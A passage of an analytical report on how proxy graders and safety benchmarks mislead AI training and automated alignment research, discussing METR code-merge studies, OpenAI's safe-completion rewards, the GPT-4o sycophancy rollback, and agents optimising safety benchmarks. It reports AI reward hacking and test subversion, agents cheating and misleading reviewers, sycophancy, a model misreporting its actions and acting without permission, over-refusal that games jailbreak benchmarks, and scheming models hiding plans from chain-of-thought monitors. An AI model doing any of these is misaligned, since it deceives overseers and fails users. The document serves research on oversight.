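In Schultzberg's terms, replacing human ideas with AI ideas raised the early overall score by 0.79 and lowered the later one by 0.56. The human ideas' lead in the later score is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. AI ideas did drop more than human ideas between the early and later grades, and that difference is significant on all four scores.

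Within each group, the early scores hardly predicted the later ones. Correlations ranged from −0.32, for excitement about AI ideas, to 0.21. With so few ideas, chance alone could produce correlations of about 0.4 in either direction, and noise in the reviews would weaken any real relationship. A modest relationship therefore remains possible.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Reviewers who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the project would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". After execution, reviewers saw the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Changes to the plans explain only a little of the drop. For six AI ideas, the researcher replaced a proposed human study with an automatic evaluation, but the gap remained when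 those six were excluded.

The early graders in this study were human experts, so it doesn't measure how well a model judge would do. A model trained to agree with them would probably also give overly optimistic grades. The later result is also a proxy, since it measures reviewers' opinions of a four-page paper rather than the idea's influence on the field years later.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

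For code, the early grade comes from a test suite, and the later outcome is whether the project's maintainers merge the change (add it to the project). Each decision takes an expert's time, though it isn't especially slow.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a study in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and considered none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence about passing code. Even if nearly 50% of passing changes were ready to merge, a sample of four could still contain none. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with 1.3 hours for the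 original maintainers to do a typical task from scratch.

A second study by METR (2026) is much stronger. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the pass rate on the tests was still 24 percentage points higher than the merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

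The adjustment is correct if maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, a model whose changes are good 40% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 49%, and the real gap would be larger than METR reports. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which could have raised the 68% and made the reported gap too large.

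Maintainers often rejected changes for poor style, but they also found some that broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The tests seemed to rarely reject valid fixes. Maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one. OpenAI found far more such cases when it audited problems that a strong model kept failing.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that models can't write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

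### Would training enlarge the error?

| Early grade | Wait for the later result | Direction of the early error | After training on the early grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score for a forecast | Often weeks or months | Unclear | Forecasts improved in three of four runs |
| Reviewers' score for a research idea | About three months | Too high, especially for AI ideas | Untested |
| Test suite for a code change | One expert review | Too high by about 24 points | Weak signs that the gap grows |

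The grading error for research ideas looks the easiest to exploit. One AI proposal planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's outputs, and a reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the speakers with a model judge, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. A policy can propose an expensive study without having to run it, so training on scores for proposals would probably produce more such proposals. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict an idea's results from past papers and using those predictions as rewards. That would tie the reward to results, but a policy could still learn to propose ideas whose success the model overestimates.

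Tests that ignore style reward tidy and untidy code equally, so they don't push a policy towards untidy code unless writing it makes passing easier. This part of the gap could therefore stay the same during training. Changes that pass without fixing the issue are more worrying, because the tests reward them. METR found that scores from the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend is also across different models from two companies, so it is weak evidence of what one policy learns from one test suite.

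Training on an early grade doesn't always widen the gap. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose the next experiment in four kinds of automated research, including the discovery of physical laws and the design of neural networks. They rewarded the policy for improving a rough measure of quality that it could see as it worked. Scores on a separate final evaluation, which the policy never saw during a project, improved in all four. The rough measure scored what the policy had actually built, so the policy could not raise it by making promises in a proposal. The final evaluation was available as soon as the policy submitted its work, so the researchers could check the rough measure without the months of work that Si and colleagues needed.

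## What developers report from graders in their own training

Companies that sell chatbots already train them with automated safety graders. Their reports cover larger models and far more users than academic experiments do, but the companies choose what to publish.

The practice goes back at least to 2022, when Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model compares replies against written principles and makes judgments that people would otherwise have to make. OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 split a content policy into clauses and grade a reply on each, like a rubric. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers and rewards it for refusing the right requests.

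*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a weakness of rewarding refusals. The model o3 gave full electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request was blunter. Its training had taught it to judge the wording of a request, although any harm would come from the reply.

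### How safe-completion training grades a reply

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training, which grades the reply instead, and the company used it for GPT-5. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written specification of unsafe outputs. For illicit wrongdoing, a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A reply can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

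Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the specification, then writes its reasoning and an answer. It can answer in full, give only general guidance, or refuse while explaining why and offering alternatives. A model judge that has the specification removes examples with unsafe answers. The policy then learns to imitate the remaining examples from the prompt alone.

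The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models. One gives each reply a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, where 0 means a severe or definite violation and intermediate values mean minor or borderline ones. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1, which can be high either because the reply does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives. The reward is

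*r* = *h* × *s*

The table applies this formula to invented scores for four replies to a question that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details left out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A policy that always refuses would therefore earn little, which addresses the worry that safety training makes models refuse too often. However, multiplying the scores also lets a harmful reply earn a high reward when the safety grader misses the harm. If the grader mistakenly gives the full instructions a 1, they earn 0.9, more than any safe reply in the table. If it makes this mistake at random with probability α, the full instructions earn 0.9α on average, which is more than general guidance earns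 when α is above two-thirds.

A competent grader should miss far fewer harmful replies than that overall. But some of the small graders in Bin Safi's audit missed nearly every harmful reply written in certain styles, and a policy that found such a style would learn to give full instructions in it. OpenAI's graders are probably much better than those small models, but the paper's main text gives no error rate for either reward model.

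### What OpenAI measured after the training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in their safety training: one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the effect of safe-completion training.

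The researchers first used model judges to grade four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. It left safety about the same when the intent was plainly benign or malicious, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

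On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of that rise follows from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3, because the training reward also favoured education and alternatives over flat refusals. The safety grades have a similar problem, because both the judges and the training reward applied OpenAI's content policies. If those policies omit some kind of harm, the reward and the evaluation won't cover it either.

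Two other checks did not use those policies. In one, a model judge rated how harmful the unsafe replies were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the other, OpenAI recruited outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison without knowing which model wrote which reply.

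| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: reply is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: reply is the more helpful one | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply is the more helpful one | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers' ratings are the best evidence that the gains were real, because the reviewers were people who used their own judgement of what was safe. The controlled pair's three-point gain in safety is small but probably not due to chance, since the standard error with 2,000 prompts is roughly one point. However, the reviewers' good records were in general office work, and people without specialist knowledge may not recognise which detail makes a technical answer dangerous.

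Both models in the controlled pair trained with automated graders. The experiment varied what those graders rewarded but not how accurate they were. It therefore supports grading replies instead of refusals, but it doesn't show how much the graders' mistakes affected the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A different kind of reward failed in public after OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed at pleasing users even when that was bad for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a first account within days and a longer one on 2 May.

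According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. During reinforcement learning the policy writes new replies that no user has seen, so the reward presumably came from a model that predicted users' ratings, though OpenAI doesn't describe this step.

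OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weighting can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, they score 0.68 and 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher whenever the users' signal has more than a third of the weight.

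Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well.

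The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The fault took about three days of use to become obvious in a product with 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

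The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI lists this feedback among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable replies, a policy trained on those clicks will do well in a test that counts them. In the experiments with model judges, a reference grader that shared the training judge's errors was a poor check for the same reason.

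The truth can also take longer than three days to arrive. In that time people noticed the flattery, but they could not find out whether the model had led anyone into a bad decision or an unhealthy emotional dependence. In the earlier account, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the target but slower to measure.

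The episode is the fullest public case of a model passing its fast tests while its effect on users was bad, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. In its earlier account, OpenAI focused on short-term feedback. In the later one, it attributed the fault to a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions, and neither account describes such a run.

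OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception block a release, even when A/B tests look good. A decision in September 2026 fits that promise. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and a co-author of the safe-completions paper, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. This time OpenAI had tests for the faults and found them before release, but the tests did not prevent training from producing them.

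### Reward hacking in developers' own runs

Reward hacking also occurs in the training of commercial models. In March 2025, OpenAI reported on an agent it was training to get partly finished software projects to pass all their unit tests. The agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. A separate model monitored the agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers) and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

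Longer training may make this behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that predicting what will score well with the grader raises the reward under almost any reward function, so reinforcement learning should tend to strengthen this tendency. It cites a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that reasoning about the grader increased during a training run for o3. That run had no safety training, so it doesn't show whether safety training would have reduced such reasoning.

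OpenAI published more about its graders after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and was also working to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders.

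In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and OpenAI describes a full one as an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines that concern graders:

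- Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, partly by having both agents and people check the training data.
- They should tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit a training environment.
- They should not let automated graders see the chain of thought.

Penalties have the same limit as the lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave studied, because the policy may learn hacks that the grader misses. Removing the flaw from the training environment is safer where possible, since a hack that no longer works earns no reward whether or not the grader detects it.

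The third guideline preserves the chain of thought as evidence of what the model plans to do. Suppose a grader reads the chain of thought and gives no reward when the model writes that it plans to fake a test result. The model can avoid this penalty by no longer faking results, or by faking them without writing down the plan. If faking is easier than doing the task, training may favour hiding the plan, and people who monitor the model would then lose their best warning. Yuan and colleagues' reward models already met this guideline, because they scored each reply using only the prompt and the final answer.

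The rule also makes graders weaker, because a grader that sees only the final answer will miss some hacks that the reasoning would have revealed. The developer therefore needs a separate monitor whose verdicts do not become rewards. OpenAI describes one in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computation. According to Help Net Security, this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

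It can be hard to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen several times. Redwood, an AI safety group outside the large developers, doesn't treat these mistakes as typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on monitoring the chain of thought. The mistakes would matter more for a developer whose safety case relied on such monitoring.

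### How far to trust a developer's account

Developers are most convincing when they report their own failures. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and academic researchers could not have run an experiment on hundreds of millions of users. Such a report shows that a failure can happen in a real product with experienced staff and several layers of testing.

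The published record can't establish how often such failures happen. Two published incidents could come from ten training runs or from a thousand, and a company may never notice a reward that makes its model slightly worse. Even a complete record might be too short for Schultzberg's test of whether a rise in an early grade predicts a better outcome. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the test needs many more past changes than that.

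OpenAI published detailed counts of faulty tests when it audited public coding benchmarks, but neither the main text of the safe-completions paper nor the two accounts of the GPT-4o update give comparable figures for the rewards used in training. A company could publish its grader's error rates at the start and end of a training run, as *No Free Checker* recommends, without revealing the prompts or the grader.

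In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Outside testing like this reduces the risk that a company reports only flattering tests of its own models. But the tests examined finished models, so a tester who found a fault couldn't tell whether a grader's mistake had caused it.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes November 2026 agreements between OpenAI and four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To assess it, they will have access to selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI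 intervened in training.

Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

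## Safety benchmarks as the target of automated research

In the training runs described so far, a grader's score changed one model. A score can also guide a search over training methods. An agent, a language model that plans and uses tools, proposes a method, tries it on a model, checks the model's scores on safety benchmarks and then proposes another method. An error in the benchmarks can favour a bad method, which developers may then use on many models. Developers learn late or never whether a model trained this way is safe when people use it.

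### How the agents search

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do research aimed at improving safety benchmark scores. They chose ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and disclosure of private information. For each failure, they picked three to five benchmarks that measure it in different ways and a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

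Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a leaderboard. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitor read the code. The agent could then train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and have a separate evaluator score it. The agents knew the target benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The rules also forbade them to train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

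Chen and colleagues added three checks. A capability check disqualified any method that made the model much worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. A hidden benchmark measured the same failure on material the agents had not worked on. The third check used an auditing tool called Petri, in which one model invented a scenario and held a conversation with the trained model. A judge then scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

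### The geometric mean of the gaps closed

The agents' score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

gap closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed 0.6 of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the *n* shares, which is the *n*th root of their product. If any share is zero or negative, the overall score is zero.

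Suppose a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. Its arithmetic mean is 0.4, the same as for a method that closes 0.4 of the gap on all three. The geometric mean is 0 for the first method and 0.4 for the second. Under the geometric mean, an agent that finds a trick for raising one grader's scores therefore gains nothing unless the model also improves on the other benchmarks.

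The geometric mean also directs effort towards the weakest result. With shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the score is 0.26. Raising the last share by 0.05 adds about 0.07 to the score, while raising one of the others by the same amount adds less than 0.01. A weak result can lower the score sharply. In one restricted run on sycophancy, the best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

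This protects against a weakness in one grader, but not a weakness that all the graders share. If three jailbreak benchmarks count every refusal as a success, a model that refuses everything will close all three gaps.

### Results and their qualifications

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand times. For the later tests, the researchers chose whichever leading method had the best hidden score. The audits are a cleaner test because the researchers didn't use them to make any choices. The chosen methods improved the audit score for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

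The winning scores on the leaderboard are too high, because each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. The benchmarks average around 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors of that size, the best would look about 9 points better than it was. The actual bias is probably smaller, since all the methods faced the same questions and the score combines several benchmarks. The hidden benchmarks played no part in the ranking, so the result on all ten doesn't have this problem.

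The capability check was also weak. A method failed only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to explain all ten, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues accept that the check only rules out a collapse in capability.

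Anthropic also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

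However, the human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents did so about 150 times. The geometric mean especially penalizes first attempts, because an idea that helps on three benchmarks but does slightly worse on a fourth scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Comparing the human ideas with the agents' first proposals would be fairer.

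### Searching on a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents on just one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Its geometric mean over the three would have been zero.

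Three teams of agents repeated the experiment for jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark. Their best methods typically closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. On benchmarks that a team had not used, the average change from its best method was within 0.03 of zero, so almost none of the gain carried over.

Many of the highest-scoring methods simply taught the model to refuse more. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% needed to pass.

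The same thing happened in a larger run where the score already covered ten kinds of harm. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri audits as the score. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, which was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Without a check for excessive refusal, the search would have selected that model. The researchers could build this check only because they had foreseen the exploit.

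### Do better benchmark scores mean better audits?

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using 100 conversations per method. The table gives the average audit scores, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
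| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard are much safer in the audits than those at the bottom, so the benchmark score does carry information about behaviour. But methods at the top are only slightly safer than those in the middle, and for deception the winner did no better than the middling method. The method near the bottom made the model more deceptive than it was before training, although its benchmark score was above zero.

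Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may be unable to get much safer in half an hour of training, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect. Luck could also contribute, because methods at the top of a noisy ranking are partly there by chance. The pattern resembles the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, where the true reward levels off while the training score keeps rising. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the true reward would eventually fall.

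### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, a monitor built on Claude models searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which deliberately produces the same bias as best-of-150 selection. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some cases fell into more than one category.

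Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers did not report any of them as a winning method. But the 2.4% includes only attempts in which the monitor caught cheating, and nobody knows how many it missed. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so as a reviewer it may have overlooked tricks that it considered legitimate as an agent. In an earlier study of automated research, Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked their reward in ways it did not anticipate.

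### What the hidden tests can establish

The hidden benchmarks show that the agents did more than fit the questions used for scoring. They test new examples of a known problem, not every form of it, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that test failures with the same mechanism as the visible ones. They distinguish, for example, between a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because it was told to, and they expect that a fix for one may not fix the other. The hidden test for power seeking used different games from the same collection, and the one for privacy used the questions about European data protection law from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

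The tests may also share errors. For jailbreaks, HarmBench, the hidden StrongREJECT benchmark and the Petri audits all rely on model judges, and an earlier audit found that the HarmBench classifier did little better than chance on disputed replies. Chen and colleagues replaced that classifier with a stronger judge after checking that it reproduced the original grades, so the new judge may have reproduced the original mistakes. If all these judges grade a harmful reply as safe when it opens with a warning, a method that teaches the model to add warnings would improve every score without making the replies safer.

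Some of the other benchmarks use fixed rules, such as matching an answer or comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to different answers. These rules have weaknesses too, but they are unlikely to be the same as a judge's. When a method improves both kinds of score, the gain is therefore less likely to be a grading error.

Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 replies. A sample this small would catch a badly broken benchmark but could easily miss a smaller fault. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of including none of them. Having people label replies from the winning methods would be more informative, since any weakness that the search exploited would be more common there.

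A test also stops being an independent check once a search uses it to score candidates. In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri audits as its target. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. The agent had used that same audit to choose its best solution from more than 50, so the comparison probably makes the solution look better than it is.

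Even perfect independent tests would not establish how these models behave in use, because all the benchmarks and audits are surrogate outcomes and the study has no later outcome to compare them with. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

### Adding up the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could make developers confident in a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned with the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). To make this estimate, someone has to decide what each experiment implies about the model and then combine the conclusions. Both are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement may be systematically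 wrong.

The first risk is that individual studies contain errors that reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that a human colleague would not, and reviewers may not know to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully.

Errors can arise even if every study is sound, because the studies may share an uncertain assumption. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is scheming and runs ten studies. A harmless model would pass all of them, and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so ten passes should lower the developer's suspicion to about 1 in 4,000.

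Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption about how models work, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming should be about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Another ten studies based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Such dependence can come from the agents, which share training data and weights, from the human reviewers, or from the methods a whole field uses.

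Researchers in other sciences also make errors of judgement, but later experiments usually correct them. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Chen and colleagues reply that it is safer to automate research on well-characterised failures, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the stronger claim that the deciding factor was "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version drops that phrase and removes "reliably" from the title. The change is justified, because fallible people built the benchmarks and fallible models score some of them.

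The reply is convincing for the search itself, because an agent can find out within an hour whether a method raises the score, and nobody has to be persuaded by its arguments. Bowkis and colleagues place this kind of work in an early stage of automation, where people still set the targets. But a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe must also decide whether the ten failures are the right ones, whether the tests are independent and how much weight to give them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that their agents have no score to optimise for failures that nobody has measured yet.

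### Judging the output and judging the process

If people can't fully assess a piece of research, they can also examine how it was produced. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. His example is a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi. The alibi is the output, and it is good evidence only if the detective also believes that the suspect couldn't have invented something so detailed, which is a judgement about the process. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligent suspect.

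Likewise, a benchmark score's value as evidence depends on how else the agent could have obtained it. Chen and colleagues' study assesses the trained model with benchmarks and audits, and the research process with code review, hidden test data and a search for cheating. Requiring agents to describe a method before seeing its results also prevents them from inventing a justification afterwards.

Neither kind of evaluation can fully replace the other. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the best may accidentally select one that exploits a flaw in the benchmarks. A process check would not catch this if the agent followed every rule. Conversely, Carlsmith points out that a code review good enough to catch innocent mistakes may miss bugs that an employee is deliberately hiding, so the reviewer also needs evidence about the employee's intentions.

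Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI system's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. If people can grade problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a system on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the system will also do well on the third. The hidden benchmarks are a modest version of this test. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm good performance on the third level without a way to grade it. Carlsmith also accepts that a scheming system could behave well on the levels people can check in order to mislead them about the rest.

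## Experiments that add a few trusted labels

People can carefully grade a few hundred outputs, but not the 100,000 or more that a training run produces. A developer can use those few hundred labels to correct either a measurement made with a fast grader or the training itself. Correcting a measurement is easier because only the average has to be right, whereas training uses the grade of each output.

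### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a policy's outputs. The developer knows from an earlier audit that it accepts 10% of bad outputs and 80% of good ones. If a share *g* of the outputs is good, the grader should accept

0.8*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) = 0.1 + 0.7*g*

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives *g* = 0.3/0.7, or 42.9%. With α for the false acceptance rate and *J* for Youden's index, the general formula is

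true pass rate = (observed pass rate − α) / *J*

The true rate is higher than the observed one because false rejections (8.6% of all outputs) outnumber false acceptances (5.7%).

Multiplying the observed rate by precision and dividing by recall, as in the correction of attack success rates, gives the same answer. But precision changes with the mix of good and bad outputs, so a developer can't reuse it for a new policy. A developer can reuse the two error rates if the grader accepts the new policy's good and bad outputs at the same rates as the old policy's. If it now accepts 20% of the bad outputs instead of 10%, the same observed 40% means that only 33.3% of the outputs are good.

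Dividing by *J* also magnifies sampling error. A 2-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 3 points in the corrected rate when *J* is 0.7, and 33 points when *J* is 0.06, the lower estimate for the safety judges on disputed replies.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, doesn't need error rates from an earlier audit. The grader scores every output, people label a random sample of the same outputs, and the developer adds the average difference between the two:

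estimate = average grade on all outputs + average of (human label − grade) on the sample

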